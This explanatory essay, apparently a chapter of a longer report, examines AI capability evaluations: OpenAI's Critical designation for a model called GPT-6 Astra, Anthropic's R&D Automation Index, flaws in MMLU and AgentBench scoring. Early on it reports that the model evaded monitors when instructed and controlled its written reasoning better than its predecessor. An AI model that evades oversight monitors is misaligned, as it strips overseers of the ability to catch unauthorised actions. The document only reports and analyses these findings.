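OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after the designation. The public version could help with defensive tasks such as checking code for flaws, but it blocked work such as writing exploits. A small group of testers received the advanced cyber capabilities first, and OpenAI planned to extend them to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The benchmark results above reflect access to those advanced capabilities, so a customer with the public version could not reproduce them.

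Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of attempts to bypass its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also extended its monitoring for unauthorised actions to all external use of Astra with tools. This monitoring depends partly on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls that reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Astra sometimes evaded the monitors when testers instructed it to.

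Most of the safeguards on development date from 7 August or earlier, when a Critical designation was only a possibility. By the time of the designation, OpenAI was relaxing some of them. It restarted its largest paused training run on 28 August, saying that new safety and security requirements were in place. It is debatable whether OpenAI met its duty to halt development. It never stopped all work on Astra, and smaller-scale training continued under stricter controls. However, the framework requires a halt only until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI described the threats that such safeguards must cover and the measures it had taken, but it did so in a blog post rather than a revised framework.

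In April 2025, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August 2026 it said only that it would "evolve" the document, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that a rewrite was under way. The designation of 1 September still used the 2025 definition of Critical. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists no new version among its posts from 7 October to 9 November, so OpenAI's first model seems to have reached the top tier before the company finished revising that tier's rules.

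### How doubt can raise a tier

Whether a model belongs in a precautionary tier depends on what the developer can rule out as well as on what the model can do. Suppose the threshold is 160 on the scale of latent ability from the first section, and testers estimate a model's ability at 150. If the estimate has a standard error of 3, the chance that the true ability exceeds 160 is about 0.04%. If the standard error is 8, the chance is about 11%. A developer who applies the tier whenever the chance is above 5% would apply it only in the second case, although the estimated ability is the same in both.

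Uncertainty about a model's abilities can grow for ordinary reasons. A perfect score shows that a model is at least good enough for the hardest task in the benchmark, but not how much better it might be. A new harness may get more out of a model than testers thought possible, or an incident may reveal behaviour that the tests missed. In each case the upper end of the range of plausible abilities rises, and a cautious developer should raise the tier even if the model has not changed. Better tests could later narrow the range and allow the developer to lower the tier again.

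Astra is only a partial example of this, because OpenAI reported that its measured abilities had also improved. Still, OpenAI mainly gained evidence between 7 August and 1 September, when the label changed from "cannot rule out" to "meets".

Using the labels to measure the speed of progress therefore requires comparing decisions made on the same basis. OpenAI went from its first High model to its first Critical one in about seven months, but it applied the High label as a precaution and the Critical label after a positive finding. The two precautionary decisions, on 5 February and 7 August, were six months apart. Neither figure shows whether Astra was ahead of trend, because OpenAI has not published a series of measurements that would show when the earlier trend would have reached the Critical threshold.

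### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026, Anthropic published the R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. The index sorts work into automation levels (AL) on a scale that Epoch AI developed, from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without any human in the loop. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task while a person directs it closely. At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. A system at AL5 would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy the solution.

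Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5. Unlike OpenAI's tiers, the index is meant to inform the public and does not itself trigger any safeguard. Raj reported in *AI is now building AI* that its purpose is to show how close the industry is to AI that builds its own successor without human help.

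Anthropic compiled the index from internal records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. If the models rated the work too highly by the same amount in both months, the rise would still be real, though its size could be wrong. Changing the rater between the two measurements could produce a rise by itself. Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators, who could rate a sample of the same records to see how often they agree with Claude.

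### A steady average and a steep share

A steady change could also produce the rise from under 1% to 26%, even though it looks like a jump. Suppose automation is a continuous quantity, so that a task can be at 3.4 or 3.9, and a task counts as AL4 once it reaches 4. Suppose also that the tasks' values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of half a level, and that their average rises by 0.15 levels every month.

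| Month | Average level | Share at 3 or above | Share at 4 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8 | 34% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 3.1 | 58% | 4% |
| 4 | 3.4 | 79% | 12% |
| 6 | 3.7 | 92% | 27% |
| 8 | 4.0 | 98% | 50% |

The share of tasks at level 4 or above grows by about 3 percentage points in the first two months and by 23 in the last two, though the average rises by 0.3 levels in both periods. At first, only unusually automated tasks are near the cut-off. As the average approaches 4, the middle of the distribution, where most tasks are, starts to cross the cut-off and the share climbs quickly. Its growth would slow again once most tasks had crossed, even if the average kept rising at the same rate.

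These numbers were chosen to resemble Anthropic's, and they come close to its results for August. They don't show that Anthropic's work changed this way, because two measurements six months apart could fit many histories, including a sudden change in one month. Monthly figures for every level would help distinguish between these histories. Even then, an average would need careful interpretation, because the steps from AL2 to AL3 and from AL3 to AL4 may differ in size.

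The cut-off also magnifies rating errors. If the raters in the example placed every task 0.15 levels too high, the share in month 6 would be 38% instead of 27%.

The share can also rise without any change in existing work. Suppose a company does 100 units of research, none of it led by AI, and then adds 35 units of experiments that it would not have run with human staff. If AI leads all the new experiments, it leads 26% of the total.

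### Who does the work, and how fast

The line between AL3 and AL4 may still be worth tracking even if tasks cross it gradually, because a person's job changes there. Someone who directs an agent closely can handle perhaps one or two at a time, while someone who only supervises can hand out many tasks and check the results. A small improvement in reliability may be enough for a person to stop watching each step, so a steady gain in ability could abruptly change how people work.

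Anthropic's staff seem to have gone some way past that point, judging by the company's other figures. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked their actions before execution and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a human. People can't follow work on this scale step by step, whatever the average automation level.

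In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary called the index the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. But the size of the speedup can't be worked out from the 26%, which is the share of the work that Claude leads. Suppose this share is based on how long tasks used to take, and the work Claude leads now takes no time. If everything else takes as long as before, the research as a whole goes about 1.35 times as fast. If Claude's help also shortens the remaining work by a third, the research goes about twice as fast.

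Other evidence on speed is disputed. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this figure, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, which tests AI capabilities, estimated that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output, assuming each line was as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, a review of an Anthropic risk report from February, METR also warned that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers in surveys on this subject, and that research could accelerate substantially before AI automates all of it.

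Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches Critical for self-improvement if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it allows OpenAI to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and to keep this up for several months. The second condition, which OpenAI calls a lagging indicator, would be slow to confirm, but it doesn't depend on how anyone classifies the work.

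## MMLU: a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, which became the usual test for comparing language models. Experts decide which of OpenAI's safeguard tiers a model belongs in, but a program can score MMLU by comparing each answer with a fixed key.

MMLU covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected 15,908 questions from free online sources, including practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination and the US Medical Licensing Examination. The test set contains 14,079 of them, with at least 100 per subject. Every question has four options, so random guessing scores 25% on average.

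Testers usually put five example questions from the same subject, with their answers, before the test question. This is called few-shot prompting, and it shows the model what to do without further training. The model assigns a probability to each of the letters A, B, C and D, and the most probable letter counts as its answer. The overall score is the share of all questions answered correctly, so subjects with more questions count for more.

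Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that human experts would score about 89.8%, but did not give the test to a group of experts. They looked up how well people at the 95th percentile did on the real exams behind the questions (about 87% for the medical licensing exam), and made educated guesses where they found no figure. The estimate therefore describes a different expert for each subject. On the scale of Morris and colleagues, a model that matched this estimate would meet the Expert standard for exam questions. Ordinary people recruited online scored 34.5%.

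### What a question asks for

One medical question describes a man who had his thyroid removed because of cancer. Surgeons tied off several bleeding vessels on the left side of his neck during the operation, and his blood calcium was low afterwards. The test-taker must choose which damaged vessel caused the low calcium. The options are one branch from each of three arteries (the costocervical trunk, the external carotid and the thyrocervical trunk) and a tributary of the internal jugular vein.

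The answer is the branch of the thyrocervical trunk. Working it out requires knowing that the parathyroid glands control calcium, that they sit beside the thyroid, and that this branch supplies them with blood. Few people know this without medical training, so a correct answer is some evidence of medical knowledge. But a model can also answer correctly by ruling out two options and guessing between the others, or by having seen the question before. It doesn't have to explain its answer, decide which blood tests to order or treat the patient.

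### GPT-3 and the effect of size

Hendrycks and colleagues tested four sizes of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Size means the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training. The team also tested UnifiedQA, a model that other researchers had trained further on question-answering data.

| Model | Parameters | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Small | 2.7 billion | 25.9% |
| GPT-3 Medium | 6.7 billion | 24.9% |
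| GPT-3 Large | 13 billion | 26.0% |
| GPT-3 X-Large | 175 billion | 43.9% |
| UnifiedQA, smallest | 60 million | 29.3% |
| UnifiedQA | 3 billion | 43.7% |
| UnifiedQA, largest | 11 billion | 48.9% |

The three smaller GPT-3 models scored about as well as guessing, and the largest scored 18 points higher. This is a jump in accuracy, and the reasons such jumps can occur as models get larger are disputed. But the largest model had more than 13 times as many parameters as the next largest, and no models of intermediate size were tested, so the score may have risen gradually over that range.

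The UnifiedQA results also make the jump look less fundamental. The smallest UnifiedQA model beat the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 with less than a hundredth of its parameters, and larger versions did better still. Small models could evidently learn to answer some of these questions, so the smaller GPT-3 models may have lacked both knowledge and practice at answering questions.

GPT-3's average also hid large differences between subjects. The largest model scored 69% on US foreign policy and 26% on college chemistry. It did better on college medicine (47.4%) than on elementary mathematics (29.9%), the opposite of what we would expect from a medical student.

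### From 49% to a plateau

*MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) shows that, in the years after GPT-3, the best MMLU scores rose quickly and then almost stopped rising. All of these scores are now out of date because developers replaced the models long ago.

| Date | Model | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | UnifiedQA | 48.9% |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 86.4% |
| Early to mid-2024 | GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude, Llama 3 400B | 86–87% |
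| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 87.4% |

The best score rose by 37.5 points in the first 30 months, or 1.25 points a month, and then by one point over the next 14 months.

Such a plateau may mean that models have stopped improving, or that the test no longer measures their improvements. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing how high a model could score and how much a one-point difference means.

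### Faulty questions

In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues had 14 experts check 5,700 questions, 100 from each subject. The experts looked for unclear questions, garbled options, questions with no correct option or more than one, and wrong answers in the key. One econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that it doesn't include. In a logic question, one formula is marked correct and another that means the same thing is marked wrong.

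Virology had the highest error rate. Of the virology questions they checked, the experts found errors in 57% and a wrong answer key in about a third. More than 9% of all the checked questions were faulty, but the sample took 100 questions from each subject, which gives small subjects too much weight. For the whole test, Gema and colleagues estimate an error rate of 6.49%, or about 910 questions.

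A model that answered every sound question correctly would score 93.5% if it never matched the answer key on the faulty ones, and about 95% if it matched the key on a quarter of them by guessing. The real ceiling may be somewhat higher, because a badly worded question can still have an obvious intended answer. A model that had memorised the key could score 100%.

Faulty questions therefore can't explain the whole plateau. GPT-4o missed 12.6% of the questions, and faulty ones can account for at most 6.5 points of this. The remaining errors, at least 6% of the test, were on sound questions.

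The faulty questions do make small differences between models hard to interpret. If two models give the same answers to all the sound questions, one will still score a point higher if it matches the answer key on an extra 15% of the faulty questions, and two points higher if it matches on an extra 31%. The higher-scoring model might have been trained on more of the answer key. Luck in the choice of questions matters less. With 14,079 questions and scores near 87%, it accounts for differences of up to about 0.8 points, so a gap of one or two points would probably recur on similar questions. But if those questions were faulty in the same way, the gap could recur even if both models did equally well on sound questions.

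Gema and colleagues also report that removing faulty questions changes how models rank. In virology, it moved Llama 3.1 405B from eighth out of ten leading models to joint first. But only 43 of the 100 checked questions were sound, and the ten models got between 37 and 40 of them right. A test that small can't reliably rank models so close together. The rise in scores is more useful than the change in rank. All ten models scored between 55% and 60% on virology before the correction and between 86% and 93% after it, so the original scores greatly understated their ability in the subject.

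### Memorised questions

Hendrycks and colleagues checked whether GPT-3 had seen the test questions in training. If it had memorised them, it should have assigned unusually high probabilities to their wording and scored best in the subjects where it did so. They found no such pattern, so memorisation probably does not explain the rise to 43.9%.

Some later models may have memorized parts of MMLU. Gema and colleagues found that, in professional law and formal logic, some models did at least as well on faulty questions as on sound ones. A model that repeatedly matches wrong answers in the key may have learned them. *MMLU-CF* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that some models reproduced the four answer options exactly when given only the text of MMLU questions.

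Zhao and colleagues built MMLU-CF as a replacement that models are less likely to have seen. They collected 2.7 million multiple-choice questions from public websites, filtered them down to 20,000 and rewrote them. They published half and kept the other half secret as the test. GPT-4o scored 73.4% on the secret half, compared with 88.0% on MMLU.

Contamination may not explain all of the 14.6-point difference, because Zhao and colleagues also chose harder questions. They had GPT-4o rate difficulty from 0 to 9 and selected questions centred on level 6, whereas nearly a third of MMLU's questions were below level 4. They also ran an experiment that applied the changes to the questions one after another, which helps to separate the causes.

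| MMLU-CF test questions | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before rewriting | 79.8% | 65.3% | 63.8% |
| Rephrased | 78.6% | 63.1% | 62.3% |
| Options also shuffled | 77.9% | 62.8% | 61.8% |
| Some options also replaced with "None of the other choices" | 73.4% | 58.2% | 57.1% |

GPT-4o already scored 8.2 points below its MMLU score before any rewriting. Rephrasing and shuffling, which should make little difference to someone who knows the answer, lowered its score by another 1.9 points. The last change lowered it by 4.5 points, but that change makes the questions harder for anyone, because test-takers must now consider whether all the listed answers are wrong.

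The 1.9-point difference is the clearest sign that scores depend on exact wording, but it was measured on questions from other websites, not MMLU. The 8.2-point difference combines the effect of harder questions with any benefit GPT-4o got from having seen MMLU, and the experiment can't separate the two. Contamination probably raised MMLU scores, but this comparison doesn't show by how much.

MMLU-CF gives some evidence that later gains on MMLU were real. On the secret questions, Llama 2 70B scored 52.2% and its successor, Llama 3 70B, scored 68.9%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 58.2% and GPT-4 Turbo scored 70.4%. If the newer models had only memorised more of MMLU, they probably wouldn't have done so much better on different questions.

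### Changes in wording and procedure

Wang and colleagues tested models with 24 reasonable versions of the prompt. A model's MMLU score typically varied by 4 to 5 points between versions, and in the worst case by 11. This is more than the difference between the leading models of 2024. A fair comparison of two models therefore requires testing both with the same prompt, and preferably with several.

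Published scores often don't meet this condition. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4o scored 87.2% when it answered directly and 88.7% when it reasoned in writing first, a method called chain-of-thought prompting. They give 87.4% elsewhere, and Zhao and colleagues give 88.0%. Picking the highest figure for one model and the lowest for another could create a gap of 1.5 points between two identical models.

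Larger discrepancies occur in single subjects. In the comparison by Gema and colleagues, GPT-4 scored 91% on all the human sexuality questions but 43% on only the sound ones. The first score came from HELM, a public leaderboard, and the two tests probably used different prompts or different methods of reading GPT-4's answers. Removing faulty questions can't explain the drop, because at least 84% of the questions would have to be faulty, and even virology had only 57%.

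### MMLU-Pro

Wang and colleagues built MMLU-Pro to separate models whose MMLU scores had become too similar. They ran eight small models on MMLU and discarded the 5,886 questions that more than four of the models got right. They then added harder questions, mostly in science and engineering, from three other collections. They used GPT-4 Turbo to write extra wrong answers, giving most questions ten options in total, and human experts checked the results. Random guessing on the finished 12,032-question test scores about 11%.

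Models scored 16 to 33 points lower on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU. GPT-4o had the highest MMLU-Pro score in mid-2024, at 72.6%, nine points ahead of GPT-4 Turbo's 63.7%. On MMLU, it led GPT-4 Turbo by about one point.

This is the best evidence that the plateau on MMLU did not mean progress had stopped. GPT-4o was the newer model, and most of its advantage did not show up on MMLU. Written reasoning accounts for part of the difference. It raised GPT-4o's score by 19 points on MMLU-Pro but by only 1.5 on MMLU, where many questions only require a model to recall a fact. When both models had to answer MMLU-Pro questions without written reasoning, GPT-4o's lead shrank to five points. A model could therefore become much better at reasoning with almost no change in its MMLU score.

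MMLU-Pro was also less sensitive to prompts, with scores usually varying by about two points across 24 versions of the prompt. However, more than half of its questions come from MMLU, and Gema and colleagues found that some of MMLU's errors remained after the experts' review.

### How common saturation is

In July 2026, researchers presented a study of 60 text-based benchmarks, including MMLU and MMLU-Pro, at the machine-learning conference ICML. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, wanted to know how many still separated the best models and which features helped. For each benchmark, they took the five best scores on a public leaderboard and calculated

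R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation index = exp(−R²)

Here s₁ is the best score, s₅ is the fifth best, and SE is the standard error of the difference between them. If the five scores are close together compared with SE, R is near 0 and the index is near 1. On MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, the five best models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. The standard error was 3.4 points, so R was 0.30 and the index was 0.92.

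Akhtar and colleagues found high or very high saturation (an index of at least 0.7) in 29 of the 60 benchmarks. That count depends heavily on how they calculated the standard error. To stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating the results, they used the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself, so the 500 problems in MATH-500 count as about 22.

On a test as large as MMLU, this choice can determine whether the test counts as saturated. Suppose the five best models score between 86% and 87%, as several did in 2024. Counting MMLU's 14,079 questions as about 119 gives a standard error of 4.4 points and an index of 0.95, which is very high saturation. Using the real number of questions gives a standard error of 0.4 points and an index of 0.002, which is very low. Akhtar and colleagues compared the two methods over all 60 benchmarks. The methods ranked the benchmarks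 similarly (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band of saturation, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the count of 29. For MMLU, the larger standard error is arguably more accurate, since prompt wording alone can move a score by several points.

The index can also be equally high for a test that models have mastered and one on which they are all stuck, because it uses the best score so far as the ceiling. LiveBench, a benchmark with regularly updated questions, had an index of 0.99 even though the best models scored only about 79%. On MMLU in 2024, the leading models had similar scores, several points below the maximum that faulty questions allow. By the study's own definitions, this looks less like saturation than stagnation, which a new kind of model can end.

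Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, though this difference was not statistically significant by itself. In an analysis of all the features together, age and the number of questions had the most consistent effects, with larger tests less saturated. Requiring written answers instead of multiple choice made no clear difference. Benchmarks made by experts were less saturated than those made by crowdworkers, but they were also newer on average.

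Keeping the test questions private gave no measurable protection against saturation. Akhtar and Reuel (2026) go too far in their conference slides when they list private test sets among the safeguards that don't work, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If half of all benchmarks saturate, we would expect two of those four to do so, or one if privacy halved the risk. Four cases are too few to detect that difference. Private questions also make it harder for models to memorise the answers, even if the best models still end up with similar scores.

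### What one letter leaves out

The rise in MMLU scores from 2020 to 2023 reflected a real gain in answering exam questions, though contamination makes its exact size uncertain. It can't show a corresponding gain in agents' abilities, because the test doesn't require models to carry out tasks over several steps. In the thyroid question, someone has already examined the patient, ordered the blood tests and picked out the relevant results. An agent doing that job would have to choose each step based on what it had learned so far, and recover from its mistakes. Two models with the same MMLU score could differ greatly in this ability, and whether MMLU scores predict agents' scores has to be tested separately.

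A harness also would not help under the standard procedure, because tools and a record of earlier steps would not improve the answers of a model that only has to choose a letter.

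## AgentBench: eight environments and one overall score

AgentBench tests language models on much of what MMLU leaves out, with tasks that can take dozens of rounds of action and response. In *AgentBench*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024) ran 29 models on 1,014 tasks in eight environments and combined the results into one overall score. OpenAI's GPT-4 came first with 4.01, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 2.32, and the 19 openly available models averaged 0.51.

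AgentBench ran every model in the same simple harness, which prompted the model for a thought followed by an action, carried out the action and returned the result. Each model had one attempt at each task. Once the record of a task grew past about 3,500 tokens (words or pieces of words), the harness left out the oldest messages, so a model gained nothing from being able to read longer texts.

### What the environments ask for

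| Environment | Example of a task | Tasks | Expected rounds per task | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Count the non-empty directories inside "/etc" | 144 | 8 | Share of tasks solved |
| Database | Find how many medals the United States won | 300 | 5 | Share of tasks solved |
| Knowledge graph | Find cyclones similar to Hurricane Marie that affected eastern North America | 150 | 15 | Overlap with the correct answer |
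| Card game | Beat a simple program in a battle between teams of fish | 20 | 30 | Win rate (70%) and damage done (30%) |
| Lateral thinking puzzles | Explain a strange story by asking yes-or-no questions | 50 | 25 | Share of the plot guessed |
| Household | Put a clean bar of soap on the countertop | 50 | 35 | Share of tasks solved |
| Web shopping | Buy a redwood-coloured queen-size bedspread set for under $70 | 200 | 5 | Match between product and request |
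| Web browsing | Find a recent post with over 10,000 upvotes and upvote it | 100 | 10 | Share of single steps that are correct |

All eight scores run from 0 to 100, but they are not all calculated the same way. Scripts check whether the agent solved an operating system task, and there is no partial credit. On the knowledge graph, a large database of linked facts, the agent gets partial credit through a measure called F1, which combines the share of its answers that are correct with the share of the correct answers that it found. If the correct answer is four cyclones and the agent names two of them and nothing else, it gets 67%. Web shopping also gives partial credit. If a customer specifies two features, two options and a maximum price, an agent that buys the right kind of product but gets one option wrong receives 80%.

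The web browsing score is the easiest to misread because it counts individual steps rather than completed tasks. At each step of a person's recorded browsing session, the agent picks a page element from a multiple-choice list and an operation such as clicking or typing. The step counts if both match what the person did. GPT-4 matched the person on 29% of steps, but even the best models completed fewer than 10% of whole tasks.

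In the puzzles, GPT-3.5 Turbo is the host and was also one of the contestants. As host, it is given the explanation of the story, answers the contestant's questions and helps to judge how many of the key points the contestant has guessed.

### A bar of soap

Liu and colleagues published full records of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo attempting the same household task, putting a clean bar of soap on a bathroom countertop. The bathroom exists only as text, so the agent types an action, such as opening a cabinet, and reads what it finds.

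GPT-4 began by checking whether it was carrying anything. Over the next eight turns it opened four cabinets and found a cloth, some toilet paper, a soap bottle, and a candle with a spray bottle. Both sinks were empty, and the toilet had only another spray bottle on it. On turn 13, GPT-4 stopped searching and wrote that the room contained no soap. That isn't a permitted action, so it received a message that nothing had happened. It examined the toilet again, then found the soap on the countertop, the one likely place it hadn't checked. It took the soap to a sink, cleaned it and put it back on the countertop on turn 20.

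GPT-3.5 Turbo made a similar plan but never got past the first cabinet. It opened cabinet 1, found the cloth, closed the cabinet and tried to examine cabinet 2. The environment replied that cabinet 1 was closed. The model output an apology, opened cabinet 1 again, found the same cloth, and repeated this sequence several more times. The household environment's rules end a run when a model gives the same reply three times in a row, and the record stops after three identical attempts to examine cabinet 2.

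Liu and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5 Turbo gradually lost sight of its plan. The harness probably contributed, because in the household environment it replaces an invalid output with the most similar valid action. The model was at cabinet 1 and should have walked to cabinet 2 before examining it, so the harness may have changed its request to "examine cabinet 1" without indicating the change. The failure is still informative, since a better agent would have tried something else once the replies concerned the wrong cabinet. But GPT-4's success also depended on a lenient rule that let the run continue after it declared failure. With a real user, that declaration would have ended the run, and GPT-4 would have scored zero, as GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

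### From eight scores to one

A plain average of the eight scores would give web shopping a large influence, because nearly every commercial model scored around 60 on it. Liu and colleagues instead divide each score by the average that an early group of models achieved in the same environment, and then take the mean of the eight results:

overall score = (s₁/m₁ + s₂/m₂ + … + s₈/m₈) / 8

Here, s is the model's score in an environment, and m is the average score there for the early group, the 27 models in the preprint *AgentBench* (2023). These averages stay fixed, so adding a later model doesn't change the scores of earlier ones. The table shows how to calculate the sum for the two OpenAI models.

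| Environment | Average of the first 27 models | GPT-4 | GPT-4 ÷ average | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo ÷ average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 10.8 | 42.4 | 3.93 | 32.6 | 3.02 |
| Database | 13.0 | 32.0 | 2.46 | 36.7 | 2.82 |
| Knowledge graph | 13.9 | 58.8 | 4.23 | 25.9 | 1.86 |
| Card game | 12.0 | 74.5 | 6.21 | 33.7 | 2.81 |
| Puzzles | 3.5 | 16.6 | 4.74 | 10.5 | 3.00 |
| Household | 13.0 | 78.0 | 6.00 | 16.0 | 1.23 |
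| Web shopping | 30.7 | 61.1 | 1.99 | 64.1 | 2.09 |
| Web browsing | 11.6 | 29.0 | 2.50 | 20.0 | 1.72 |
| **Mean** | | | **4.01** | | **2.32** |

A score of 1 therefore means that a model did about as well as the average of that early group. GPT-4's score of 4.01 means that it did about four times as well, averaged over the environments, but not that it solved four times as many tasks.

The method fixes the problem with web shopping but gives the puzzles a large weight only because the models of 2023 did badly on them. Those models averaged 3.5 on the puzzles, so one point there adds as much to the overall score as 8.8 points on web shopping (30.7/3.5). A model with full marks everywhere would score about 10.1, with 35% of that coming from the puzzles and 4% from web shopping. A model that solved every puzzle and failed every other task would score 3.57 and beat Claude 3 Opus, which came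 second with 3.11.

This affects one of the paper's conclusions. Vicuna-13B and Llama 2 13B share a base model, but Vicuna was trained further on conversations with ChatGPT. It scored higher on AgentBench, 0.93 to 0.77, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that high-quality training conversations make better agents. But Vicuna's entire lead comes from the puzzles, where it scored 8.0 and Llama scored 0. Llama is ahead on the other seven environments combined.

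The choice of early models also affects the ranking. Of the 27, 19 were openly available models, most of them small and many with scores near zero. If Liu and colleagues had divided by the averages of the eight commercial models alone, GPT-4 would still lead, with 1.83, but the next three models would finish in the opposite order. Claude 2, Claude 1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 2.49, 2.44 and 2.32 using the averages of all 27 models, and would score 1.07, 1.12 and 1.14 using only the commercial ones. There is no reason to prefer either order, so it's best to treat the three as tied.

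### Where GPT-4's lead came from

The household tasks account for 35% of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the card game for another 25%, though together they make up only 70 of the 1,014 tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo was ahead on databases and slightly ahead on web shopping, which together have 500 tasks.

With so few household tasks, chance can noticeably affect the scores. A success rate of 78% on 50 tasks has a standard error of about 6 points, so GPT-4's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 66% to 90%. (One appendix lists 134 household tasks, but every published household score is a multiple of 2%, which fits 50.) GPT-3.5 Turbo's 16% is far below this range, so GPT-4's lead over it on household tasks is real. The difference between Claude 1.3 at 58% and Claude 2 at 54% is only two tasks and could easily be chance. The card game has 20 matches, so one extra win adds at least 3.5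 points.

GPT-3.5 Turbo leads GPT-4 on databases only because of its score on updates. The database score is the average of three success rates, for looking up data, inserting new rows and updating existing ones. GPT-4 achieved 32% on all three, while GPT-3.5 Turbo achieved 21% on lookups, 23% on insertions and 66% on updates. It seems unlikely that the weaker model was twice as good at changing a value in a table. Liu and colleagues also had Claude 2 prepare a small new batch of insertion and update tasks, to check whether the model that wrote the originals had biased them. GPT-3.5 Turbo still led on the new updates, with 92% to GPT-4's 66%, but GPT-4's success rate had doubled on tasks that were meant to be equivalent.

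None of this shows a jump over time. Liu and colleagues compared the June 2023 versions of both models, and there were no earlier AgentBench scores from which to calculate how many months ahead of trend GPT-4 was. The evidence on model size is mixed. Llama 2 scored 0.34 with 7 billion parameters, 0.77 with 13 billion and 0.78 with 70 billion. The last result surprised Liu and colleagues, so they reran the experiment and got the same result. They suggest that the largest model had too little training for its size, or was poorly trained to follow instructions.

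### How the runs ended

Liu and colleagues recorded why each run stopped. In the table, "completed" means only that the run ended normally, whether or not the answer was right. The figures are averages over all models, and I leave out the small share of runs in which older models exceeded their context limit.

| Environment | Completed | Invalid format | Invalid action | Reached the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
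| Operating system | 75.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 23.9% |
| Database | 37.9% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 8.0% |
| Knowledge graph | 30.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 67.9% |
| Card game | 51.2% | 38.5% | 10.2% | 0.0% |
| Puzzles | 14.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.5% |
| Household | 13.1% | 0.0% | 64.1% | 22.1% |
| Web shopping | 54.9% | 17.2% | 0.0% | 27.8% |
| Web browsing | 56.6% | 0.0% | 8.4% | 35.0% |

More than half of the database runs ended because the model did not write its reply in the required form. Under the task instructions, any reply that fits none of the permitted patterns is an immediate failure. Even GPT-4 made this mistake when told to change the capacity of the Princeton Tigers' team to 45,000. It correctly explained which command, table and value to use, and then wrote that it would execute the operation. But it left out the required "Action" label and gave only a template of the command, so the run counted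 as a failure. Mistakes like this could explain GPT-4's poor result on updates.

In the household tasks, most runs ended with an action that wasn't permitted. This seems to conflict with the rule that replaces invalid output with the nearest valid action, but the rule may cover a different kind of error.

A hypothetical example shows how much formatting can matter. Suppose an agent plans well enough to solve 80% of tasks, each task takes 30 rounds, and one badly formatted reply ends the run. If the agent formats 95% of its replies correctly, it gets through all 30 rounds 21% of the time and solves 17% of the tasks. If its developer trains it to format 99% correctly, it gets through 74% of the time and solves 59%. The score more than triples, though the agent plans no better. On tasks of five rounds, the same training would raise the score only from 62% to 76%. All-or-nothing metrics in general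 have a similar effect.

Such a gain is real, because an agent that can't write a valid command is useless, and a developer who fixes the problem has improved the product. But the gain is narrower than it looks from the score, and a more forgiving harness could produce much of it without any change to the model.

Formatting also helps explain the gap between commercial and open models. Commercial models completed 61.5% of their runs and open models completed 39.1%. Invalid formats and invalid actions ended 10.6% of commercial runs and 24.0% of open ones, a difference of 13 points. The rest of the gap comes from runs that reached the limit, which were 12 points more common among open models. A few commercial runs also ran out of text space, which narrows the gap slightly.

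Most runs that reached the round limit would probably have failed even with more rounds. In over 90% of the runs that reached it, at least two of the last ten replies were nearly identical, as in GPT-3.5 Turbo's search for the soap. The limit can matter more for agents with better training. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) compares models before and after reinforcement learning on agent tasks, including database tasks similar to AgentBench's. The trained models' advantage shrank, disappeared or even reversed as the turn limit tightened. Two testers who set different limits could therefore disagree about whether the training had worked.

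### The function-calling version

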